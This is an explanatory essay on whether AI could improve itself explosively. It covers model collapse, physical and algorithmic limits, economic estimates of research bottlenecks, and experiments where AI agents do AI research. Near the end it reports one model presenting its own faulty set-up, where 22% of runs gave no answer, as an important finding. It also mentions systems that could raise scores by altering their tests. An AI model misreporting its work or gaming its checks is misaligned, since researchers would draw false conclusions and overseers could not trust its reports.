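A model that learns imperfectly from another may end up worse than its teacher. In a simple model where each generation learns only from N samples of the previous one, each generation loses on average 1/N of the remaining variety. With 1,000 samples, about 37% of the original variety is left after 1,000 generations. This is one form of model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models gradually lose the rarer things that people write.

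A small amount of outside data can prevent this. In another of their models, each generation mixes some real data into its training. If the share of real data is a half in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on, both the share and the original error shrink towards zero. After 99 rounds, the share is 1%, and 1% of the original error remains. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half the original error remains for ever, because the total correction over all the rounds is too small.

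The correction can come from sources other than people. AlphaZero generated all its own games, but the rules of chess determined who won. A proof checker can reject a bad proof, and timing a new program can show that it is slower than the old one. Zenil and colleagues do not count any of these as closed loops. They think science is harder to automate because researchers often have to invent the test as well as the theory.

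More computing time can also let a program learn more from the same data. Zenil and colleagues give the example of a list with 1,024 places, one of them marked. The list contains ten bits of information about where the mark is, but a program that has time to read only half of it learns 5.5 bits on average and would need more time to learn the rest. Similarly, a large number determines its prime factors, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation.

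Zhang and colleagues mention a related limit from Matt Mahoney, who argued in 2010 that the information in a closed self-improving program can grow only logarithmically. Anyone with the original program can recreate its state after n steps if they know n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. A trillion steps therefore add only about 40 bits. But a program can gain a lot of ability while gaining little information in this sense. The rules of chess, the training program and the starting value for its random numbers would be enough to recreate the trained AlphaZero, so by Mahoney's measure it gained almost no information as it went from random moves to superhuman play.

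Experiments with language models are consistent with this. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on feedback they generate themselves improve at first, then level off below models trained with reliable outside labels. The early gains probably come from knowledge the models already had but used inconsistently.

The information argument therefore limits what a program can achieve without an outside test of its work. This is a serious objection to the idea that a model could become superintelligent just by generating text for itself, but not to the loop that AI companies are trying to build, which runs experiments and measures the results. Zenil and colleagues say in their paper's title that the singularity is "not near" without the synthesis of symbolic models, but they define this broadly as building explicit hypotheses, such as programs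 or equations, and testing them. Neural networks can qualify, and the researchers think the leading developers are already moving in this direction.

### Universal AI and hard problems

AIXI, an uncomputable agent, is the upper limit of the scale of universal intelligence. Programs can approach AIXI but never equal it, so there is room for improvement above every level a real machine could reach. The theory doesn't specify where humans fall on the scale, so we can't use it to work out how much of that room is above human level.

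Researchers disagree about whether today's methods lead towards this ceiling. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict text can be seen as a limited version of AIXI's prediction method, and that this version improves with scale. Zenil and colleagues tested the idea by having 26 versions of language models, with up to 35 billion parameters, predict sequences of digits generated by small programs.

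An ideal predictor of this kind combines many rules and gives each some weight. If it gives 10% of the weight to a simple rule that counts how often each digit has appeared, it can never fall more than 3.32 bits behind that rule. After 24 digits, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind that rule and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. Larger models were not clearly closer to the ideal. However, the leading companies' models are much larger than those tested and can write and run programs to find a pattern, which the test did not allow. A model could also be poor at this task and still be good at AI research.

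Hardness results describe how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. For many important problems, every known method that always finds the best answer takes time that grows exponentially in the worst case. If the work doubles each time the problem grows by one unit, a computer a million times faster can handle problems only about 20 units larger in the same time. Walsh cited the difficulty of such problems as one argument against a runaway process.

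But the worst cases of a hard problem may be rare. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a standard example of a hard problem, yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points in a microchip layout. Good approximate answers are often much easier to find, and a machine designing its successor needs only a better design, not the best possible one. Many hardness results also depend on unproved assumptions. One common assumption is the exponential time hypothesis, and Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations of it produced by AI.

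### A proven ceiling for one algorithm

In November 2026 OpenAI published a proof of a limit on matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computing in large AI models. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The usual way to multiply two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a faster way, which divides each matrix into four blocks and combines them so that seven block multiplications are needed instead of eight. Repeating this within each block reduces the total to about n^2.81, where the exponent is log₂ 7.

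Over the next half-century, mathematicians lowered the exponent to about 2.371, and many expected it to reach 2, the lowest possible value because the answer alone has n² entries. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is possible. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) then each gave an explicit method based on much larger blocks than Strassen's.

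OpenAI's November proof shows that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains how the proof works. If a faster method existed, people could use it repeatedly to shrink networks that check whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than another theorem allows. OpenAI also gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions, for multiplying two n-by-n tables, for any n.

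For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the usual method takes a trillion multiplications, and any method needs at least 500 million. So a self-improving AI, however intelligent it became, could cut the number of multiplications by a factor of 2,000 at most.

Yet little follows from the result about how much more efficient AI could become. Exponents leave out constant factors, and Pass calls the new method "galactic" because its constants are too large for anyone to use it on tables of practical size. Maier also expects no change in practical computing. The limit applies to exact products of arbitrary tables, so developers can still use approximate products, tables that are mostly zeros, or models that need fewer multiplications. AI has already become more efficient without a better exponent. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance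 has fallen about threefold a year, mainly through many small changes.

### Energy, matter and the speed of light

Physics limits computing hardware. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision calculations a second and uses 700 watts, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per calculation. That is about 240 million times the Landauer limit for one bit, but each calculation involves many bits. If it erases about 1,000, the chip uses roughly 240,000 times the minimum, which leaves room for about 18 doublings of energy efficiency. Those doublings would take about 30 years if efficiency improved by a factor of 1.5 a year, the rate at which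 Genewein and colleagues say computing per dollar has improved. Newer chips are more efficient, so they have slightly less room to improve.

The Landauer limit applies only to computers that erase information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

Physics also limits the speed and memory of any computer made of matter. In 1962 Hans Bremermann combined E = mc² with quantum theory and concluded that a kilogram of matter can process at most mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second, where h is Planck's constant. In 2000 Seth Lloyd used a later theorem about how quickly a quantum system can change state to get a figure four times as high, 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. He also calculated that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could store about 10³¹ bits.

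If each of the H100's calculations counts as 1,000 elementary operations, a kilogram of matter at Lloyd's limit would be about 5 × 10³² times as fast as the chip, or roughly 109 doublings. No foreseeable engineering would come close to that limit, because all the computer's mass would have to be in the form of usable energy, at a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees.

These limits rule out singular growth in computing speed for any finite amount of matter, but growth could still look singular for a long time before reaching them. Chalmers's series of ever faster doublings takes four years in total and, starting from today's chips, would reach Lloyd's limit only in the last tiny fraction of a second.

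Delays are likely to matter much sooner. Light takes a microsecond to travel 300 metres, so parts of a large data centre that far apart cannot coordinate faster than that, which sets one lower limit on generation time. Genewein and colleagues also point out that some experiments can go only as fast as the physical processes they involve. A faster computer does not make an organism grow faster, and simulation helps only where it is accurate enough.

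### How much room there is above human level

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so its efficiency is physically possible. A one-gigawatt data centre that matched that efficiency could do the work of 50 million brains. Genewein and colleagues set the standard for ASI at roughly the work of 50,000 experts done ten times as fast. That would take the equivalent of 500,000 brains, or about 10 megawatts at the brain's efficiency, which is a hundredth of the data centre's power and far below any limit set by physics.

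How much more a machine could achieve with the extra computing depends on the problem. If the work doubles each time the problem grows by one unit, even a computer at Lloyd's limit could solve problems only about 109 units larger than an H100 could in the same time. For other problems, such as multiplying matrices or checking a proof, the same computer could handle vastly larger cases. Genewein and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell from the known limits whether an ASI could achieve particular things, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain.

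## How fast AI research gets harder, and whether computing power holds it back

The laws of physics leave computers plenty of room to improve, so whether a self-improvement loop would take off depends on whether better AI raises research output faster than research gets harder. In Jones's model, it does if r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, is above 1. The simplest versions of the model include labour as the only input to research, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If they can't get more of it, a huge increase in AI labour might achieve little.

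### How fast the inputs are growing

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three annual factors: a 1.5-fold gain in computing per dollar from better hardware, a 2.5-fold increase in hardware investment, and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten years at that pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion, though errors in the three factors would compound too.

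*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates growth of more than thirtyfold a year. It combines the growth in computing power used for the largest training runs, about 4.5-fold a year, with the same threefold gain from algorithms. It also includes another threefold gain from work that developers do after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools. That last figure is an informal estimate by Anthropic.

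Of all these factors, algorithms matter most for a loop that runs on software alone, because they can improve without new chip factories. They are also the hardest to measure. The threefold figure comes from models released up to 2023. To study newer ones, Anson Ho and colleagues put many benchmarks on a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which let them compare models that had never taken the same tests. They then worked out how much of the rise in scores came from extra computing power and how much from better software. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, developers need about six times less computing each year to train a model of the same capability. (Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks trends in AI.)

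MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, a gain of 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the models that set a new low for the computing power needed to reach each level of capability. A commenter objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, account for most of the result. Their developers are widely believed to have used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models look unusually efficient by comparison. The estimate may therefore accurately measure how quickly other developers catch up with an expensive model but overstate how quickly the best algorithms improve.

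### From growth rates to r

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that a common way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Because growth compounds, each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If efficiency triples each year while inputs quadruple, r is ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.8. If efficiency grows sixfold instead, r is about 1.3, and the model predicts an explosion.

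| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if inputs double each year | r if inputs quadruple each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 16-fold | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | 5.9 | 3.0 |

These values are illustrative, but those in the right-hand column are plausible. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You calculates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has roughly tripled each year. A company whose staff doubled each year while its computing quadrupled could fall in either column, depending on which input the analyst counts.

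In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made an early attempt to measure r for software, as part of a survey of methods for estimating how research effort produces ideas. According to Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Erdil and his colleagues found that r could be above 1, but the evidence was imperfect and varied by context. In Forethought's 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that feedback from AI labour could outweigh diminishing returns.

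Neither study implies that software research escapes the fishing-out effect. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that both studies found better software alone does not make further progress easy enough to sustain an acceleration. In both, an explosion needs the extra labour that better AI supplies.

Later work by Davidson and co-authors (2026) covers both networks of technologies that improve one another and the economic growth that pays for more research. In such a network, progress could accelerate even with an r below 1 for software research, if better chips and higher investment made up the difference. However, progress would then have to wait for factories to make the chips.

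### Why r is so hard to pin down

Some of the uncertainty comes from algorithms that work better at larger scales. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 10 to 50 times as efficient at large scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. At small scale, advances of this kind brought little benefit or made results worse. If a company discovers such an algorithm and trains a much bigger model with it, part of the measured efficiency gain comes from the extra computing power. A loop running on a fixed stock of chips would not get that part of the gain.

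Davidson uses made-up numbers to show how to correct for this. Suppose a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model. The 2026 algorithms then look 3.3 times as efficient. A fairer test would train the 2026 algorithms with only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the 2026 algorithms are really only 2.5 times as efficient.

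In this example the correction lowers r by about a quarter, enough to bring 1.3 down to the threshold. But Davidson expects the real effect to be small, because AI companies probably compare old and new algorithms every few months, and the size of training runs changes much less in that time than in a year.

Better technology can also help research in two ways, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models separately. When technology improves by 1%, AI does η% more research with each unit of computing, and the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The second effect may matter more while people still do some essential tasks, because no amount of AI labour can make up for those. Yet data on efficiency capture only the first effect, since the falling price of last year's capabilities is almost no help in predicting how many tasks AI will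 take over next year.

Even a perfect measurement of past r would describe research done mostly by people, and λ may be different for copies of one AI.

### What a hundred times as much labour would do

The better labour can replace computing power, the less a shortage of it would hold research back. Researchers can design better experiments, pick the most promising ones and try ideas on small models first. But even very clever researchers may eventually have to test an idea with a large, expensive training run.

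Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more computing per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits the output. Whitfill and Wu combine computing power for research, K, and labour, L, into research effort F:

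F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, reflects the importance of computing. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ L^(1−γ).

Suppose K and L both start at 1 with equal weights, and AI then multiplies labour by 100 while computing stays fixed. If σ is 2, then ρ is ½ and research effort rises to

(½ × 1 + ½ × √100)² = 5.5² = 30.25.

If σ is ½, then ρ is −1 and effort rises only to

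1 / (½ + ½ × 1/100) = 1.98.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Highest possible effort with fixed computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu also work out when a software-only loop would produce explosive growth. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition applies: r must be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must be above 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when the weights are equal. If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping, so growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

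Given ordinary diminishing returns, a σ just below 1 rules out singular growth from software alone, but it may not rule out much else. At σ = 0.9, research effort could rise several hundredfold before reaching its ceiling. For the bottleneck to prevent even a short burst of fast progress, σ would have to be closer to ½.

Some forecasts assume an even tighter bottleneck. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on investment in computing, and its model excludes a software-only singularity by construction. The model is useful for estimating how METR's time horizon would change if growth in computing slowed before 2030, but it can't be evidence that the bottleneck exists.

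### Two conflicting estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek covering 2014 to 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, so Whitfill and Wu could see how much the companies shifted towards it.

In the baseline version, the computing input is the total computing power available for research. The companies' computing per employee rose so much that the estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. With that value and equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise research effort about 35-fold.

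Their other version counts near-frontier experiments, meaning test runs about as large as the training of the company's best models. These experiments need more computing as models grow, so their price rose faster than wages even though computing itself got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, as one would expect if experiments couldn't be replaced with labour. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

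I would put little weight on either number, and less on the second.

The companies don't publish how they divide their computing power, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that research always used a third as much as training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so the second estimate depends almost entirely on changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources.

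Which version is right depends on whether small experiments are a good guide to large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand experiments with the computing power of one full-size run. A fixed advantage like this doesn't remove the bottleneck in the second version, but an advantage that grew as AI improved could. It would grow if AI got steadily better at predicting large results from small tests, because each experiment would then need less computing power.

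### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, returned to the problem in September 2026 with a broader model. They examine under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in human labour or training compute. Better algorithms affect further progress directly, usually by making it harder, and indirectly, by producing more capable AI that helps with research. The indirect effect is the gain in AI capability multiplied by how much capability speeds up research. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency directly raises the pace of improvement by 0.6%. It also raises AI capability by 0.4%, and each 1% gain in capability raises the pace by 0.8%. The pace then rises by 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92% in total, less than the 1% gain in efficiency, so growth slows. If each 1% gain in capability instead raised the pace by 1.1%, the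 total would be 1.04% and growth would accelerate.

To apply this to real systems, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. That is currently too low to sustain acceleration, but the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. It could also fall if people, data or computing power became a bottleneck.

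Anthropic's recent acceleration shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In November 2026 METR estimated that AI capabilities at the company were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes the report as finding no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns so far. But Anthropic was also buying far more computing power, and a shortage would not show up while supply was growing that fast.

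METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share drops below half once the growth in research computing is included. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so σ is 1. If computing power stayed fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour would speed up progress about 13-fold, and an endless explosion would require r above 1.8.

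### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. He added that computing remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

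The statement about algorithms supports those who think an explosion is possible, because it suggests that capabilities can rise quickly without much larger training runs, as a software-only loop would require. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also said that progress might speed up further as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

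However, the research behind small training runs may still have been expensive. A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million if H100 chips run at 40% of their top speed and rent for $2 an hour each. That is less than half a percent of what Anthropic now spends on computing in a year. Much of the rest serves customers, but the company could have run an enormous number of experiments to find its better algorithms. Nobody knows how many of those algorithms it would have found with a fixed supply of chips.

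Kaplan's remark about research computing supports the sceptics less than it might seem to, because an input can be the most important one and still be replaceable. If σ is 1 and computing has a weight of 0.6, computing matters more than labour, yet a hundredfold increase in labour alone would make research effort about six times as large. The remark is evidence that γ is high, but the strength of the bottleneck depends mainly on σ.

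If the best models need only modest training runs while the computing available for research keeps growing, a company can run more near-frontier experiments each year. That would ease the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second version, at least while companies keep buying chips.

Kaplan also published a curve of Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. OpenAI had released its own curve a month earlier. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Better algorithms and larger training runs both reduce this loss, so we can't tell from the curve alone which caused the change.

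### An experiment that could settle it

More data from companies would help. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly report how they allocate their computing power. But labour and computing have grown together for years, so even complete records might not show what would happen if only one grew.

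A randomized experiment could test whether computing power holds back AI research. A company would give many research teams the same starting code and goal of reducing the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard. It would assign each team at random to one of four conditions: the usual resources, ten times the AI labour, ten times the computing power, or ten times both. It would test every team's algorithms at the same training scale to avoid the bias that Davidson describes.

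In Whitfill and Wu's model with equal weights, ten times the labour alone raises research effort 4.3-fold if σ is 2, but only 1.8-fold if σ is ½. The results from the teams with ten times both inputs would show how much parallel work overlaps, which gives λ. The results from the teams with extra computing would help to estimate computing's weight, γ. If the experiment ran long enough for efficiency to double several times, the company could also measure how quickly further gains became harder to find, which gives β and therefore r.

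The company would have to repeat this with models of different sizes. If extra labour helped just as much with large models as with small ones, the computing bottleneck would look weak. If it helped less as the models grew, Whitfill and Wu's second version would be closer to the truth, and a loop limited to today's chips would probably slow down early.

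## How much of AI research AI can do so far

Extra AI labour speeds up research only if AI can do the research. By 2026 AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic and beating skilled people at some kinds of experiment, but it did badly when nobody had defined success in advance. The kind of help also matters, because a tool can make researchers faster for years without getting better at improving itself, and so without creating the feedback loop a singularity needs.

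### A test for real recursion

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, distinguish an AI agent from its improver, which is whatever proposes changes to the agent, tests them and decides which to keep. If the improver stays the same, the agent may still get better each round, but this is ordinary optimization. The process is recursive only if the improver itself changes, later rounds use the changed version, and that version produces larger gains than the old one would have.

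To test whether a revised improver is better than the original, researchers give both the same starting agent and the same budget, then compare the results. Suppose the starting agent solves 50 problems out of 100. If the old improver turns it into one that solves 55, and the new improver into one that solves 60, the new improver is better. The rise from 50 to 60 would not show this by itself, because the old improver might have done just as well. The researchers also need a test that the system cannot alter, because otherwise it may raise its scores without becoming more capable.

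Liu and colleagues describe two experiments of this kind with MetaRSI-v1, a research system that revises its own policies for updating data, models and the software around them. In the second round of one experiment, the revised improver added 7.2 points to the system's score, while the original added 4.9. After five rounds they had added 26.2 and 20.7 points in total, so the benefit carried over to later rounds. But the gains shrank from round to round with both improvers, and over 40% of the revised improver's final lead came from the second round. The matched budgets also left out the resources used to make the revision.

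The other system, AIDE², rewrites a research agent while the program that directs the rewriting stays fixed. Its developers tried replacing that program with one of the agents AIDE² had discovered. They ran the discovered agent and the original program three times each, for 50 steps, and the scores were about 0.780 and 0.782. These scores are too close to tell whether the discovered agent was better at improving research agents.

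The shrinking gains in MetaRSI-v1 fit the fishing-out effect, though a test with a maximum score could also produce them. An intelligence explosion would need gains that persist over many rounds while the rounds get shorter. Liu and colleagues don't treat either experiment as proof of accelerating recursion.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it picks an agent, has that agent edit its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Less successful versions can stay in the archive, since they may have better descendants. Its developers reported in 2025 that 80 rounds raised the system's score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test in which AI has to fix real bugs in open-source software. Scores rose less in a comparison run where only the original agent wrote the changes, which is some evidence that the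 agents in the main run had become better at improving agents.

However, the language model inside the agents never changed, and neither did the rules for choosing and testing them. The system improved only the software around the model, and Ord expects this kind of fast loop to run out of useful changes. New models have raised scores on the same test by more. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from solving a few per cent of SWE-bench to nearly all of it in two years.

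Research on the Huxley Gödel Machine, a related system, found that an agent's current score can be a poor predictor of how good its descendants will be. A program that always keeps the highest scorer may therefore discard one that is better at producing improvements. Cooperation between agents is not an easy fix, since Liu and colleagues cite a study in which agents that learned from one another did not consistently beat agents that worked separately with the same resources.

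### Better algorithms and chips

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves algorithms instead of agents. Language models suggest changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a scheduling method that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and that it had simplified a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip.

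Another of AlphaEvolve's discoveries made one operation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself ran on Gemini models, so AI did help to build its successors here. The effect was small because the operation was a small part of training. Running 23% faster shortens the operation by about 19%, so a 1% overall saving implies that it took up only about 5% of training time, and even making it instantaneous would have saved no more than that.

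Many such gains could add up to a large one. But AlphaEvolve can work only on problems for which someone has written an automatic evaluator, and better chip designs don't help until factories have made the chips.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on how much of its own work AI does.

| Measure | Earlier figure | 2026 figure | What it leaves out |
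|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by Claude | A few per cent, before February 2025 | Over 80% in May | Who decided what to build |
| Code added per engineer per day | Level in 2024 | 8 times as much, April to June | Whether the code was needed |
| Research staff's estimate of their output with AI | Output without AI | About 4 times as much in March | Errors in people's estimates |
| Success in the most open-ended coding sessions | About 26%, six months before | 76% in May | Whether people would agree with the AI judge |
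| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3-fold in May 2025 | About 52-fold in April | Choosing the goal |

Anthropic says the eightfold growth in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The fourfold figure is the median answer from 130 employees. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

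Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic would probably never have given anyone the job, so the estimate doesn't show that it saved four years of work.

More output per person doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor. In November, METR estimated a doubling in the pace of progress, while employees had reported a fourfold rise in their own output.

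The 52-fold speed-up is closer to research. Anthropic gives each new model the same training code and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up, so Claude is now far better than people at this task. But the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

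OpenAI said in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller one, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the models' capabilities and safety doesn't mention this contribution.

### A research project with a score

Anthropic also let a group of Claude agents run a whole research project on how a weak AI model could supervise the training of a stronger one. This matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings.

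Anthropic scored the humans and the agents by how much of the gap between the two models they closed. Suppose the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong model would answer 80% correctly if trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 70% under the weak model's supervision, the method has closed half the gap. In the experiment, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, for about $18,000.

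The comparison is not quite even, since two people work only about 80 hours in a normal week. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. More seriously, the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents' method scored very well but was less useful for solving the problem the score was meant to represent.

### Research questions without a score

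Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions with no score attached. These were the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so an agent could not find the answers on the web. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for.

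For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, an additional computing budget and full web access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would any other submission.

The agents handled the engineering without trouble. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Yet both papers were clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the other scored 1.

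The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human authors had first tried, but they then made poor decisions about what to do next. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, when a quick test looked promising. The other agent considered six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and never returned to them in the 110 hours it had left. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

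The agents also made poor use of criticism. Each could send drafts to its own AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and noticed many of the faults that the experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software. The model found more realistic data than the Claude agents had, but otherwise failed in much the same ways. It spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on small tests of different ideas, leaving little for testing its best idea properly.

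Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The human authors had worked on their questions for months, though the agents left so much of their budget unused that more time might not have helped them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They could not test one of the strongest models of the time, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research.

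Earlier reports that AI had written acceptable papers are weak evidence that AI can do research. In 2025 an AI system's paper scored high enough to be accepted by a workshop at an AI conference, but it was one of three that the developers had submitted. NeurIPS, another AI conference, has tested its reviewing by sending the same papers to two committees. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee, so a developer who submits enough papers will probably get one accepted by luck.

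### Newer models and Epoch AI's own work

More capable models came out in the autumn, and Epoch AI tested them on its own staff's work, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing charts. It grades the results by the standards it applies to its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on the length of their output so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A researcher who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion, and finding the mistake would have required checking the set-up by hand.

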